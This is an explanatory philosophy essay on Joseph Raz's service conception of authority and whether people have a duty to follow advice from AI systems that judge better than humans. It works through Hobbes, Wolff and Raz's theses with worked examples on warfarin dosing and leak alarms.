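# Raz's service conception of authority and whether we must follow superhuman AI advice

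## Advice, command and the case for obeying a superior adviser

The service conception of authority is an account of when one person's instructions bind another. Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a philosopher of law, developed it from the 1970s onwards. It holds that an authority is justified by serving the people under it. Roughly, a person ought to follow someone else's directives if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following them than by relying on her own judgment. Raz had legislatures, courts and regulators in mind, but an AI system that judges better than any human being would seem to pass the same test. If so, people who ignored its advice would be failing in a duty, not just passing up useful advice.

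Whether that follows depends on what authority is and how it differs from good advice. Philosophers worked out most of the distinctions long before AI systems could give advice.

### Authority over belief and over action

A doctor who diagnoses gout gives her patient a reason to believe that he has gout. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a reason to keep to it. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), which uses similar examples, the doctor is a theoretical authority, someone whose judgment is a reason to believe something, while the legislature is a practical authority, one whose directives are reasons to act. A directive is an instruction meant to settle what its subject, the person it addresses, is to do.

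A practical authority can impose duties, not just give people another consideration to weigh. A speed limit places a new duty on drivers, much as a promise does on the person who makes it. Experts, or theoretical authorities, claim no such power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), they need not even claim that anyone owes them belief, let alone obedience. A patient who ignores a diagnosis may be foolish, but he does not wrong his doctor.

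The distinction is less clear when the doctor adds "and give up beer", because she is now telling him what to do. On the ordinary reading she is still only a theoretical authority, because her words are evidence that beer is bad for him and his reason to stop is the gout. Some philosophers, including Heidi Hurd, have argued that no authority can be more than theoretical, and that even a government is at best a guide to duties people already have. The more common view is that governments, at least, can create duties by issuing directives.

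Having authority is also different from having the power to get one's way. Robert Paul Wolff (1970) illustrated the difference in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, a chapter of his book *In Defense of Anarchism*. A thief with a gun has power over his victim, but nobody thinks the victim owed him the wallet. People pay their taxes even when they think they could get away with not paying, because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that the government has a right to the money. Someone has de facto authority if people acknowledge his right to command, and legitimate authority if he really has that right, so that his directives bind them. A prankster in a reflective jacket who waves cars down a side street has only de facto authority over the drivers who turn.

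Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call an authority "legitimate" when its subjects accept it. Philosophers call this de facto authority. This difference in usage matters for AI because an experiment showing that people follow a machine's advice, and even that they think they ought to, does not by itself show that they ought to.

### "Because I told you to"

Most theorists agree that legitimate authorities give content-independent reasons. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, calls a reason content-independent when changing the content of the instruction changes neither whether the reason exists nor how much it weighs. The example is a parent who tells a child to go to bed "because I told you to," without mentioning benefits such as not being tired in the morning. If the parent told her to eat her peas instead, she would still have to obey, for a reason of the same weight.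 If a stranger told her to go to bed, she would have no such reason. The reason therefore depends on who is speaking, and the content of the instruction determines only what she has to do.

Writers on authority usually distinguish advice from commands, since good advice normally gets its force from the merits of what it recommends. The distinction is less clear with expert advice. Adams remarks in passing that reasons for belief can also be content-independent, and that this matters for understanding expertise. The gout patient cannot check the diagnosis, so he believes it because of who made it, and he would have believed a diagnosis of stress fracture just as readily.

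The difference between the patient and the child shows when the speaker is wrong. If the laboratory mixed up the blood samples, the patient never had the reason to give up beer that he thought he had, but a child whose parent has misjudged how tired he is still has to go to bed, on most views. An AI adviser whose reasoning nobody could follow would be like the doctor to an even greater degree. People would accept everything it recommended because of the source, which would look exactly like obedience to an observer.

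### Counsel and command

In chapter 25 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people confuse advice with commands because both can be phrased as "Do this", and that they often choose whichever reading suits the conclusion they want. He distinguished the two by the reasons behind them. Someone who commands offers no reason beyond his own will, while someone who counsels takes his reasons "from the benefit that arriveth by it to him" whom he is addressing.

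Hobbes drew three consequences. First, a command aims at the good of the speaker, while counsel aims, or at least professes to aim, at the good of the hearer. Second, a man can be obliged to obey a command, for example because he has covenanted to, but he cannot be obliged to follow counsel, "because the hurt of not following it is his own". If he promises to follow it, Hobbes thought, the counsel becomes a command. Third, nobody has a right to be another man's counsellor. Anyone who demands the post shows that he wants to learn the other's plans or gain something else from him.

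The middle point is the one that bears on AI advice. Hobbes's reason for it fits the gout patient, who himself suffers if he keeps drinking, better than it fits a minister whose adviser urges her to evacuate a valley before a flood. If she ignores the advice, other people drown. Much of the chapter concerns counsel to sovereigns, whose mistakes also harm their subjects, yet Hobbes did not address this difficulty.

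Hobbes wrote that a good counsellor has no interests that conflict with those of the person he advises, reasons closely and in plain words, has long studied the business at hand, and has access to the relevant intelligence. He distrusted advice that came with vehement urging, which he took as a sign that the speaker was serving himself. Where a subject has infallible rules, as engineering has geometry, he wrote that "all the experience of the world cannot equal" the counsel of someone who has learned the rule. Such an adviser would be close to unbeatable within his field, but Hobbes gave him no right to obedience.

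Raz's account complicates Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command. Hobbes thought counsel was distinctive because it is given for the hearer's sake, but on Raz's account a legitimate authority's directives should also rest on reasons that apply to the people who receive them. If commands can share this feature of counsel, a superb adviser is closer to a legitimate authority than Hobbes allowed, and it is an open question whether anything still separates the two.

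### Wolff's challenge

Hobbes held that people are free to reject advice but can owe obedience to a command. Wolff doubted that they can owe such obedience. He argued that because people can choose how to act and can reason about their choices, they have a continuing obligation to take responsibility for what they do. This means gathering knowledge, examining their motives, predicting outcomes, criticising their principles and making the final decision themselves. Someone who does this is autonomous. She may do what another person tells her, but never because he told her.

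For Wolff, authority is a right to obedience, and obeying a man means doing what he says "because he tells you to do it". So a person who meets her obligation to be autonomous cannot also acknowledge a duty to obey, and no state has legitimate authority over people who live as they should. Wolff gives the example of a passenger on a sinking ship, who may follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because everyone else is following them and confusion would cost lives. She is not obeying the captain, since she would follow another passenger's orders if everyone else were following those instead.

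Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, clarifies that Wolff did not conclude that people must resist the state, only that it lacks the standing it claims. Gur also points out that Wolff's argument is a priori. It concerns the idea of justified authority, so having better rulers would not answer it, and by the same reasoning neither would having a perfect machine.

Wolff was writing about governments, but parts of his argument also apply to advice. He said that a responsible man learns about his obligations as a mathematician learns from other mathematicians, by hearing arguments whose validity he can see for himself, and not as people learn from an explorer, by accepting reports of things they cannot see. A person who follows advice without being able to understand the reasoning behind it accepts it as she would an explorer's report. Wolff likewise thought that a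 patient who commits himself to whatever treatment his doctor prescribes gives up his autonomy in matters of health, even though no one has commanded anything.

Wolff then conceded that giving up one's autonomy to the doctor is plainly reasonable, and that in a world full of technical expertise one may wonder whether it is ever reasonable not to. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that autonomy is a person's primary obligation. It also leaves room for Raz, who, as Gur observes, did not deny the importance Wolff gave to autonomy and argued that authority is compatible with it.

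### The superhuman adviser

In this debate, a superhuman adviser is stipulated to be an AI system that judges better than any available human in some range of matters, and that can recommend but not compel. The range may be narrow, such as heart surgery or flood defence. The system commands no police and does not operate the sluice gates, so a human always makes the decision, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. The definition does not guarantee that people can tell when they have such an adviser.

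Real systems in late 2026 fit the first half of this description in some fields and not in others. They solve important open problems in mathematics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that in August they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest. They are at most level with the best human forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that they had likely drawn level (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a statistically negligible 0.26 points a question, and that four of the professionals outscored every individual bot.

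These contests measure prediction, which is only part of giving advice. An adviser on surgery has to estimate the odds of survival and also judge correctly how much a year of pain should count for this patient against the chance of ten more years of life.

The case for deferring to these systems predates them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field, which is far more than a superhuman adviser has to do. He argued that on most topics its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true, and that "We should therefore defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible." To defer is to adopt another's judgment because it is theirs, and Bostrom called his principle epistemic deference. He applied it to the choice of a superintelligence's values. The people who build a superintelligence must make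 that choice, but their own ideas about value may be badly mistaken, so he suggested leaving some of the thinking to the superintelligence itself.

His principle makes the superintelligence a theoretical authority, one whose opinions people should adopt, but it does not establish a duty to obey. Establishing that duty requires a theory of practical authority that accepts superior judgment as a credential, and most theories do not. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence with power to govern could be legitimate, and finds that liberal and democratic theories mostly count against it. John Rawls, for example, required that citizens be able to follow the reasons their rulers give. Rost describes Raz's conception as a "narrower path" because it requires subjects to assess an authority's track record but not to understand its reasoning.

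### The argument in seven steps

The argument for obeying a superhuman adviser takes that path. It runs as follows.

1. The adviser judges better than we do.
2. Directives that help us act better on our reasons bind us.
3. We can know that the adviser is better.
4. On these matters, deciding well is more important than deciding for ourselves.
5. So the adviser's recommendations bind us, and overriding them is irrational.
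6. What holds for one person holds for a people.
7. Since we defer by choice, we still rule ourselves.

A woman with a failing heart valve would like to put off surgery until her daughter's wedding. Her AI adviser recommends operating this month. It has a better record in such cases than she or any cardiologist (step 1), and she can look the record up (step 3). She wants to live and to be well enough to enjoy it, and she will better achieve these aims by following the adviser than by relying on how ill she feels (step 2). She values choosing the date herself, but less than getting it right (step 4). By this argument, she now has a duty to have the operation this month, and it would be irrational of her to wait.

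Step 2 is Raz's main thesis in brief, and steps 3 and 4 correspond to conditions he attached to it. None of them involves consent. A. John Simmons and Leslie Green, in a tradition that goes back to John Locke, hold that only a person's consent can give someone else the power to impose duties on her. Raz's test concerns how well a person would act, so the woman with the heart valve may meet it without ever having agreed to anything.

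Step 5 contains two claims, one about duty and one about rationality, and either can be true without the other. A man who cheats on his taxes, sure that nobody will find out, breaks a duty but may be perfectly rational. The gout patient who believes his doctor, wants above all to be free of pain and drinks anyway is irrational, but he has broken no duty to anyone. Step 5 also extends step 2's claim about directives to recommendations, which Hobbes's distinction was meant to prevent.

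Step 6 extends the argument from the patient to the public. A health ministry deciding which operations to fund could consult the same adviser, as could a parliament setting the budget, though the citizens affected may disagree about what they want. Step 7 is meant to reassure people who find this alarming. On this view, a people that chooses to follow the adviser and remains free to stop governs itself as much as it did before. Wolff would have called the choice a forfeiture of autonomy, which people can make whenever they like and which leaves them responsible for everything they do afterwards.

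## Raz's account of when a directive binds

Step 2 of the argument, that directives bind us when they help us act better on our reasons, is a rough version of a theory that Raz set out more carefully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he conceded that many readers had found the account implausible, and that it might look too thin because it relies on very few ideas. He modified some of those ideas and defended the rest. The theory consists of three theses and two conditions, and whether an AI adviser can bind anyone depends on details that step 2 leaves out.

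Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz had two puzzles in mind. The theoretical puzzle is how anyone could create a duty simply by expressing an intention to create it, as legislatures seem to do. The moral puzzle is how a person could ever have a duty to submit her own judgment and will to somebody else's. Raz's answer to the theoretical puzzle is that A has authority over B if and only if there are sufficient reasons for B to have duties at A's say-so. He admitted that this does not settle whether anybody ever has such reasons, and most of his theory is an attempt to describe them.

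### The arbitrator

Raz introduced his ideas through a case in which two people refer a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by her decision. Suppose they are neighbours, Khan and Lewis, and the garden wall between them has collapsed. Khan blames last month's storm, while Lewis blames the roots of Khan's oak. The arbitrator digs up some roots, looks into the storm, reads an old letter about repairs and decides that Khan must pay two thirds of the cost.

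The arbitrator's decision gives Khan a new reason to pay two thirds. She was supposed to consider the facts about the wall, such as the storm and the roots, and her decision is meant to sum them up, so Raz called it a dependent reason. If Khan weighed the decision against the storm, he would be counting the storm twice.

The decision is also meant to replace the reasons it sums up. Before the hearing, Khan could refuse to pay on the ground that the storm was to blame. Afterwards he cannot, even if he still believes it, because the arbitrator's job was to settle that question. There would be little point in having an arbitrator if each neighbour followed her ruling only when he agreed with it. Placani notes that Raz compared this to *res judicata*, the legal doctrine that the same parties may not reopen a matter once a competent court has decided it.

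Raz thought the parties could still disregard the ruling if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk at the hearing, or if important new evidence turned up. An ordinary mistake about the roots would not release them, because on his view there would be little point in having authorities if their decisions bound people only when they were correct.

### What a directive rests on, and what it replaces

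Raz drew two general claims from the arbitrator example. According to the dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives on reasons that apply to the subjects whether or not anyone issues a directive, and that bear on what the subjects should do in the circumstances. Real authorities often fall short of this standard. Raz also allowed authorities to follow these reasons indirectly. For example, a tax office may choose a deadline partly to suit its staff, provided that on the whole it acts on the reasons that apply to taxpayers.

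A person can have reason to do things that don't serve her own interests. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a government helps them do so by setting up an efficient and fair tax system, though some of them end up poorer. Raz therefore avoids the difficulty that Hobbes's account had with the minister and the flood, because the lives of the people in the valley are among the minister's reasons, and probably the weightiest.

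The dependence thesis matters for machines because a system can be very accurate about the wrong thing. Suppose engineers trained the heart-valve adviser only to minimise deaths within a year. Its recommendation to operate this month would then ignore the daughter's wedding, one of the patient's reasons. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, reads the thesis strictly, as a condition that commands come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the subject's reasons. A system that merely matched the patient's scan to thousands of earlier ones might fail that condition however good its results, because it would not be trying to assess or weigh the patient's reasons. Raz's own wording allows for indirect routes, so it seems to leave room for a system that bases its recommendations on a patient's reasons because its designers found out what they were and built it to respond to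 them.

According to the pre-emption thesis, when an authority requires an action, that fact is a reason to perform the action, and it excludes and replaces some of the subject's other reasons. Raz analysed this as a combination of an ordinary reason to do what the directive requires and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. He called the combination a protected reason and held that an exclusionary reason prevails over the reasons it excludes "not by weight but by kind".

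A binding directive excludes only some reasons. A manager who tells an employee to restock the shelves may exclude the employee's view that sweeping the floor would be more useful. But the fact that the top shelf is about to fall down may lie outside the manager's authority, in which case it still counts in deciding what to do. Whether an exclusionary reason excludes a consideration depends on the exclusionary reason's scope, not on how weighty the consideration is. By 2006 Raz had also made clear that a directive does not exclude reasons in its own favour, so a driver who keeps to the speed limit partly because children are nearby does nothing wrong. Critics doubt that it can be rational to set aside good reasons in this way.

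### Who has authority

Neither thesis identifies who has authority. The neighbours' agreement seemed to settle that in the case of the wall, but most people have made no such agreement with their legislature or with a piece of software. Raz's answer was the normal justification thesis. The 1986 version holds that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the subject will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him if he accepts the supposed authority's directives as binding and "tries to follow them" than if he tries to act on those reasons directly. These reasons exclude the directives themselves. If they included them, almost any order would pass the test, because a person who accepts an order as binding is more likely to do what it requires.

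In later work Raz usually wrote of conforming to reasons where he had earlier written of complying with them, and Kirby explains the difference. Someone conforms to a reason if she does what it favours, whatever her motive. She complies with it if she also understands the reason and acts because of it. If a driver slows down on a bend because of a sign, she conforms to the reason for slowing down, such as flooding on the road, even if she hasn't noticed it. Authority improves conformity, but it could hardly ensure compliance with the underlying reasons, since under the pre-emption thesis the subject is supposed to stop acting on some of them.

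Raz also held that reasons are facts, which normally do not depend on what anybody believes. A man who is sure that his chest pain is indigestion has a reason to go to hospital if it is a heart attack. Without this assumption, the thesis would give an AI adviser little claim to authority, because the AI could not know a person's reasons better than she did if her reasons were whatever she believed them to be.

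Placani tests the thesis on a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who has no interest in water toys seems to have no reasons about them for the board to serve. But she wants the club to run well, and the board is better placed than she is to manage the marina, so the ban can bind her. Raz called such rules opaque, meaning that a complete statement of the rule would not show what is good about the action it requires. A recommendation to take four milligrams on Thursdays and five on other days is also opaque, but on this account it can still bind.

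### Two conditions

Even an authority that passes the test does not bind a person on matters she should decide for herself. The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, it be better to conform to reason than to decide without the authority's help. The club member who does not care about water toys easily meets this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Alf, for whom a team of government psychologists could choose better friends than he would choose himself. It may still be better for Alf to act on his own imperfect understanding of friendship, in which case the psychologists have no authority over whom he befriends. Kirby connects the condition with Raz's wider view of autonomy, in which people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing projects and relationships.

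Raz introduced the knowability condition in his 2006 essay. He argued that authority is useful because it helps people act better on their reasons, and that they can use it reliably only if they can form reliable beliefs about who has authority and what the directives are. Otherwise, they would follow the right person only by luck. He concluded that someone has authority only if people could identify them as having it. The condition is met if an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would give people this knowledge, even if they have not yet investigated. A patient might therefore need to look harder into a system that schedules heart surgery than into one that reminds her to stretch. Philosophers disagree about how demanding the condition is.

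Raz's three theses depend on one another. Khan can stop acting on his own view of the storm without ignoring the storm, because the arbitrator was supposed to take it into account. If she had tossed a coin, pre-emption would mean ignoring his reasons. The dependence thesis explains how a directive can stand in for a person's reasons, and the normal justification thesis explains when it should. Both are needed because an arbitrator may consider all the right reasons and still weigh them less well than the neighbours would.

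### Whose judgment, and on what

The normal justification thesis compares how well a particular person would do by following an authority with how well that person would do alone. An adviser can therefore have authority over someone who would do worse alone, even if the adviser is not the best in the world or better than most people. For example, a mediocre navigator can have authority over a passenger who has never read a chart. Similarly, an AI system does not have to be superhuman to pass this test for many people on many questions, and some systems probably passed it long before anyone called them superhuman.

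The comparison also has to be made one subject at a time. In *The Morality of Freedom* Raz wrote that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority over the safety of drugs, and that someone who had lived beside a river all his life might not be subject to its authority over navigation of that river. The same government could still have authority over the pharmacologist when he navigates the river, and over the river dweller on drug safety. States claim authority over everyone in their territory on any subject they choose to regulate, so Raz doubted that any state had all the authority it claimed. But states can coordinate what large numbers of people do, an advantage the pharmacologist lacks.

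An AI system with an outstanding record in cardiology would therefore gain no authority over its users' diets or marriages, and perhaps not over all of cardiology. Raz came to hold that a body has authority over a field only if there is no part of the field where people can know that it fails the test. If doctors discovered that the system did badly with pregnant patients, it would have no authority over their treatment, even if it did well on average. People can apply this condition by sorting cases into kinds in advance and noticing which kinds go badly. They do not have to check every recommendation before accepting it, which would defeat the purpose of having an authority.

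An adviser's better judgment is not enough to give it authority, because Raz's test depends on how well its subjects would act if they tried to follow its directives. The 1986 version describes a subject who accepts the directives and tries to follow them, and the 2006 version describes one who intends to be guided by them. People who try to follow directives can still misread them, forget them or apply them to the wrong case. Following them can also cost money. If a person loses half a day's pay to get each recommendation, that loss is a reason against following the directives, and it should count when comparing this with acting on their own judgment.

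### One system and three patients

A hypothetical medical AI recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause bleeding. The right dose can change from week to week, so patients have regular blood tests. The AI reads each week's result and recommends a dose for the next seven days. It is right in 90 weeks out of 100.

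Three people take the drug. Ines is a haematologist, a specialist in blood disorders, who gets her own dose right in 94 weeks out of 100. Tom drives a bus. When he relies on his own judgment he stays on last week's dose, which is right in 60 weeks, but he can follow instructions exactly. Walter, a retired printer, also gets it right in 60 weeks by staying on the same dose, and he often misapplies instructions. He confuses the tablets, which come in several strengths, and carries out a recommendation correctly only 55 times in 100. If he tried to follow the system he would take the right dose in about 50 weeks, which is 55 per cent of the 90 in which the recommendation was correct. (This assumes that his slips are unrelated to the system's mistakes and never happen to correct them.)

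Suppose the developers improve the system until it is right in 98 of the weeks, more often than any living haematologist, which makes it a superhuman adviser on this one matter.

| Patient | Right doses in 100 weeks, relying on own judgment | Following the first version | Following the superhuman version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 94 | 90 | 98 |
| Tom | 60 | 90 | 98 |
| Walter | 60 | 50 | 54 |

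If the other conditions hold, the first version has authority only over Tom. Ines would do worse by obeying it. The superhuman version has authority over Tom and Ines but not over Walter, and improving its judgment further will not change that. Even a system that never made a mistake would get Walter to only 55 right doses, fewer than he manages alone. The superhuman version judges better than all three patients, so step 1 of the argument is true of each of them, but it does not follow that Walter has a duty to obey, and he would be right to ignore it.

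Walter's position would change if a pharmacist packed his tablets into a box with a compartment for each day. Walter might then carry out nearly every recommendation correctly, and the system would gain authority over him without becoming more accurate. It could just as easily lose authority over Tom if a redesigned screen led him to read Tuesday's dose as Thursday's.

Counting weeks is crude, because the thesis concerns how well people act on their reasons and some errors are much worse than others. If Walter's usual mistake is to take a double dose, following the system is more dangerous for him than the table suggests. If Tom misses half a shift for each blood test and his health has been stable for years, the extra weeks at the right dose may not be worth it to him, and then the system has no authority even over him. The system's record with doses also has no bearing on whether he should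 take warfarin at all, which depends on how he compares the danger of a stroke with that of a serious bleed.

### When the conditions are not enough

Raz presented the normal justification thesis as the *normal* way to establish authority, not as a complete test. Placani reports that in 2010 Raz accepted that the thesis and the independence condition are not always sufficient for legitimacy, and that other moral considerations may matter. This is important for the argument about AI advice, in which a duty to obey is supposed to follow once the adviser is better, people can know it, and being right comes first on the matter in question. All three conditions could hold for Tom, and he could still have a moral objection to the system unrelated to its accuracy, for example that its developers had taken other patients' records without permission. Raz's caveat leaves open whether such an objection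 would defeat the system's authority.

The caveat also partly answers critics who think the service conception justifies too much. Kenneth Einar Himma, a legal philosopher, objected that it places no substantive limits on what a legitimate authority may do. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) rejects this objection, finding that Raz did limit an authority's jurisdiction, though "reluctantly and equivocally".

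Exceptions can also work in an authority's favour. According to Kirby, Raz thought that in marginal cases the value of people's consent to an authority, or of their respect for it, could justify one that would otherwise fall just short of the test. In general, though, consent could not justify an authority that failed the test. The example of the arbitrator may mislead here, since her authority appears to come from the neighbours' agreement. Raz used it to show how a decision relates to the reasons behind it, and his explanation of where authority comes from does not rest on agreement.

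### The reply to Wolff

Wolff argued that a person who takes responsibility for her actions cannot also accept a duty to obey. Raz thought Wolff wrongly assumed that an autonomous person decides every question for herself on its merits, a misconception for which, Raz said, nobody had argued. A person can use her judgment to decide that on certain matters she will do best to follow someone else. Raz compared this with keeping promises, taking advice and relying on technical devices. In each case, he wrote, a person keeps her "ultimate self-reliance" because she uses her own judgment to identify the authority.

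Tom can give this answer. He looked at the system's record and his own, thought about what he wanted from the treatment, and concluded that he should take the doses it recommends. His judgment is about how to choose doses rather than what each week's dose should be, and he can revise it if the system's record gets worse. Wolff would reply that Tom has given up his autonomy in matters of health, like the patient who commits himself to his doctor's prescriptions, though Wolff admits that this is reasonable.

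How much the reply to Wolff achieves depends on what "autonomy" means, and Kirby points out that Raz used the word in two ways. In an early essay (1979), Raz held that reason never justifies giving up one's autonomy, meaning the right and duty to act on one's own judgment of what ought to be done, all things considered. He called this a principle of rationality. Tom satisfies it because he judges, all things considered, that he should follow the system. In most of Raz's work, however, autonomy is the value of being part author of one's own life, which other values can outweigh. A woman who let an AI adviser choose her career, city and friends after carefully checking its record would satisfy the principle but have very little autonomy in this second sense. The reply to Wolff does not address that loss, and only the independence condition protects against it.

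The reply has a second weakness. It works for Tom because he recognised the system's authority for himself, but Raz was inconsistent about whether a subject must do that. Kirby finds passages that require the subject to believe that the authority meets the conditions, and others that imply she can be bound without believing it. Suppose a nurse tells Tom's neighbour to take whatever dose the screen shows, and the neighbour obeys without thinking and does better as a result. If the system has authority over her, Raz could not answer Wolff by saying that she exercised her judgment in accepting it.

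He would then need to deny that people have the duty of autonomy Wolff described, a blunter answer that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from the first. On this view, the neighbour acts well because the system reliably connects what she does with the reasons she has, even though she never thought about those reasons or the system. A defender of authority can consistently hold this, but he can no longer tell the neighbour that she was relying on herself when she obeyed the screen.

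## Replacing one's own judgment or weighing the advice

A person can let a better adviser's recommendation replace her own judgment, or she can weigh it as strong evidence alongside everything else she knows. Tom, the bus driver who takes warfarin, lets the system's dose replace his own guess, and Raz's pre-emption thesis requires this of anyone bound by a directive. Defenders of the total-evidence view think he should weigh the recommendation with his other evidence, however good the system is. If they are right, overriding even a superhuman adviser will sometimes be rational, and step 5 of the argument for obedience needs at least an exception.

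### Reasons not to act on reasons

Pre-emption relies on exclusionary reasons, which Raz illustrated with the example of Ann, who has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. After a long and upsetting day, she turns the offer down because she is too tired to trust her own view of its merits, not because she thinks it is a bad one. Raz took her tiredness to be a reason not to act on those merits. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, replies that Ann could just as well be weighing ordinary reasons. The risk that she has misread the terms because she is tired, for instance, counts against signing like any other risk. He concludes that ordinary reasons can do everything in deliberation that exclusionary reasons do.

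Throughout his career, Raz took an exclusionary reason to be a reason not to be moved by certain other reasons. *Requiem for a Concept* (Moore, 2023) distinguishes this from two other readings, in which an exclusionary reason cancels the other reasons, so that they no longer affect what it is right to do, or is a reason not to think about them. Khan, whom the arbitrator told to pay for most of the garden wall, may therefore go over the evidence about the storm as often as he likes. Raz saw no harm in a person rehearsing the arguments for amusement or exercise, so long as he did not trust his own conclusion enough to act on it.

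Moore doubts that expert advice excludes any reasons for action. Like the diagnosis of gout, advice changes only what people should believe about the reasons they already have. In 1975 Raz held that when a friend who knows the stock market advises an investor, the advice gives her an exclusionary reason, but Raz seems to have changed his mind by 2010. If Moore is right, the dispute about advisers is mainly about belief, and the question is whether an adviser's opinion should replace a person's other evidence.

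### The track-record argument

Raz's best-known argument for pre-emption compares rates of error. Suppose a person knows that she is wrong more often than an authority on some range of questions. She still forms her own view each time, but gives the authority's answer some extra weight when they disagree. Where the extra weight changes her answer, she makes only as many mistakes as the authority does, but where she keeps her own answer, she does no better than before. She can match the authority's record only by adopting its answer whenever they disagree. Raz assumed that she had no other relevant information, and much of the later debate concerns that assumption.

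Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's argument from action to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler 2014) sets out the parallels between her account and Raz's. In Zagzebski's version of the pre-emption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it that replaces a person's other reasons. Her counterpart to the normal justification thesis is that a person should accept someone's authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Raz accepted at least part of this, writing that people do not benefit from expert advice unless they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence.

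McMyler thinks Zagzebski stretched the idea of authority too far. In one of her examples, a woman looking for a lecture room follows people she knows are going to the lecture, and Zagzebski counts their belief about where the room is as authoritative. McMyler objects that those people have not told the woman anything, and authority is a power people exercise by doing something, such as giving an order or vouching for a fact. This objection applies less to an AI adviser that issues recommendations. McMyler also doubts that there can be second-order reasons for belief at all. Ann can have a reason not to act on the merits of an offer, but it is harder to see what would count as a reason not to believe what good evidence supports.

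### A thousand alarms

A simple case shows how much the track-record argument proves. Nadia works for a water company whose sensors raise alarms, half of which turn out to be leaks. She listens to the pipe each time and judges whether it is leaking, and she is right 70 per cent of the time. An AI system that reads only the sensors is right 95 per cent of the time. Each is as good at recognising leaks as at recognising false alarms. Their errors are independent, so on any given kind of alarm Nadia is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. Over a thousand alarms, their answers come out like this:

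| | Nadia right | Nadia wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 665 | 285 |
| System wrong | 35 | 15 |

Nadia and the system disagree about 320 alarms, or 32 per cent, and the system is right about 285 of those, or 89 per cent. If she always follows the system, she gets 950 answers right. If she overrides it in a fifth of their disagreements, picked at random, she changes 64 answers, which corrects 7 mistakes and adds 57. Her accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent.

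The result does not depend much on the errors being independent. If the system were wrong only where Nadia was right, they would disagree about 350 alarms, and the system would be right about 300 of them, or 86 per cent. If it were wrong only where she was also wrong, it would be right in every disagreement.

People do not override at random, and experiments are needed to show how well they choose. Overriding improves Nadia's record only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements where she does it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has suggested deferring except when one is certain that the expert is wrong. This would work if Nadia felt certain that the system was wrong on exactly the 35 alarms where she is right. But if she could identify those alarms reliably, she would be the better judge of them, and on Raz's account the system would have no authority over her about them.

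Arnon Keren, another critic of Zagzebski, proposed suspending judgment in some disagreements. If Nadia did so in all of them, she would give 680 answers and only 15 would be wrong, a much lower error rate than the system's. But she would also give up 285 correct answers to avoid 35 mistakes. That may suit a historian who can leave a question open, but Nadia has to decide whether to send out a digging crew.

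She could also weigh the two verdicts correctly, an option missing from the track-record argument. Before anyone investigates an alarm, a leak is as likely as not. The system is 19 times as likely to report a leak when there is one as when there isn't (95 divided by 5). Nadia is 2⅓ times as likely to hear nothing when there is no leak as when there is one (70 divided by 30). If the system reports a leak and she hears nothing, the odds of a leak are 19 divided by 2⅓, or about 8 to 1, which is 89 per cent, as before. Her own evidence would have to favour "no leak" by more than 19 to 1 to make that the better answer, and it never comes close. If she weighs the verdicts correctly, she will therefore give the same thousand answers as if she had let the system decide.

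Suppose a colleague calls to say that he was flushing the pipe when the alarm went off, which the system cannot detect. If this news favours "no leak" by 50 to 1, the odds against a leak become 50 to 19 and Nadia should override the system. If it favours "no leak" by only 10 to 1, a leak is still almost twice as likely as not. Most people would call 10 to 1 strong evidence and might well override the system because of it.

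So on yes-or-no questions like these, pre-emption and correct weighing give different answers only when a person has strong evidence that the adviser lacks. The track-record argument therefore counts against weighing badly, for example by giving one's own impressions far too much weight. The only reason it gives to prefer pre-emption to weighing well is that pre-emption is easier.

Weighing can also matter when it does not change the answer, because it changes how confident a person should be. A leak is about 98 per cent likely if Nadia and the system both report one, and about 89 per cent likely if the system reports one and she disagrees. Suppose that digging up a busy road is worthwhile only if a leak is at least 92 per cent likely. She should send the crew if she agrees with the system and wait if she doesn't. If she let the system's verdict replace her judgment, she would put the chance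 at 95 per cent and send the crew either way.

### Valid reasons and clear mistakes

On Raz's account, a reason may be good even if someone ought not to act on it. Khan, for example, has to pay his two thirds even if the storm really did bring down the wall. Hurd and Moore, among others, have objected that ignoring valid reasons is irrational, since a rational person does what all her reasons taken together favour. Gur's objection is more moderate. According to Himma, he accepts that there can be reasons about reasons but denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely.

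Nadia's case suggests a partial reply. When she follows the system in every disagreement, she sets aside good evidence about the 35 alarms she has judged correctly. But she cannot tell those 35 from the 285 she has judged wrongly, and if she acted on her own evidence in all of them, she would lose far more than she gained, so it is rational for her to set it aside. The reply fails once she can tell that a particular alarm is different, as she can when her colleague rings.

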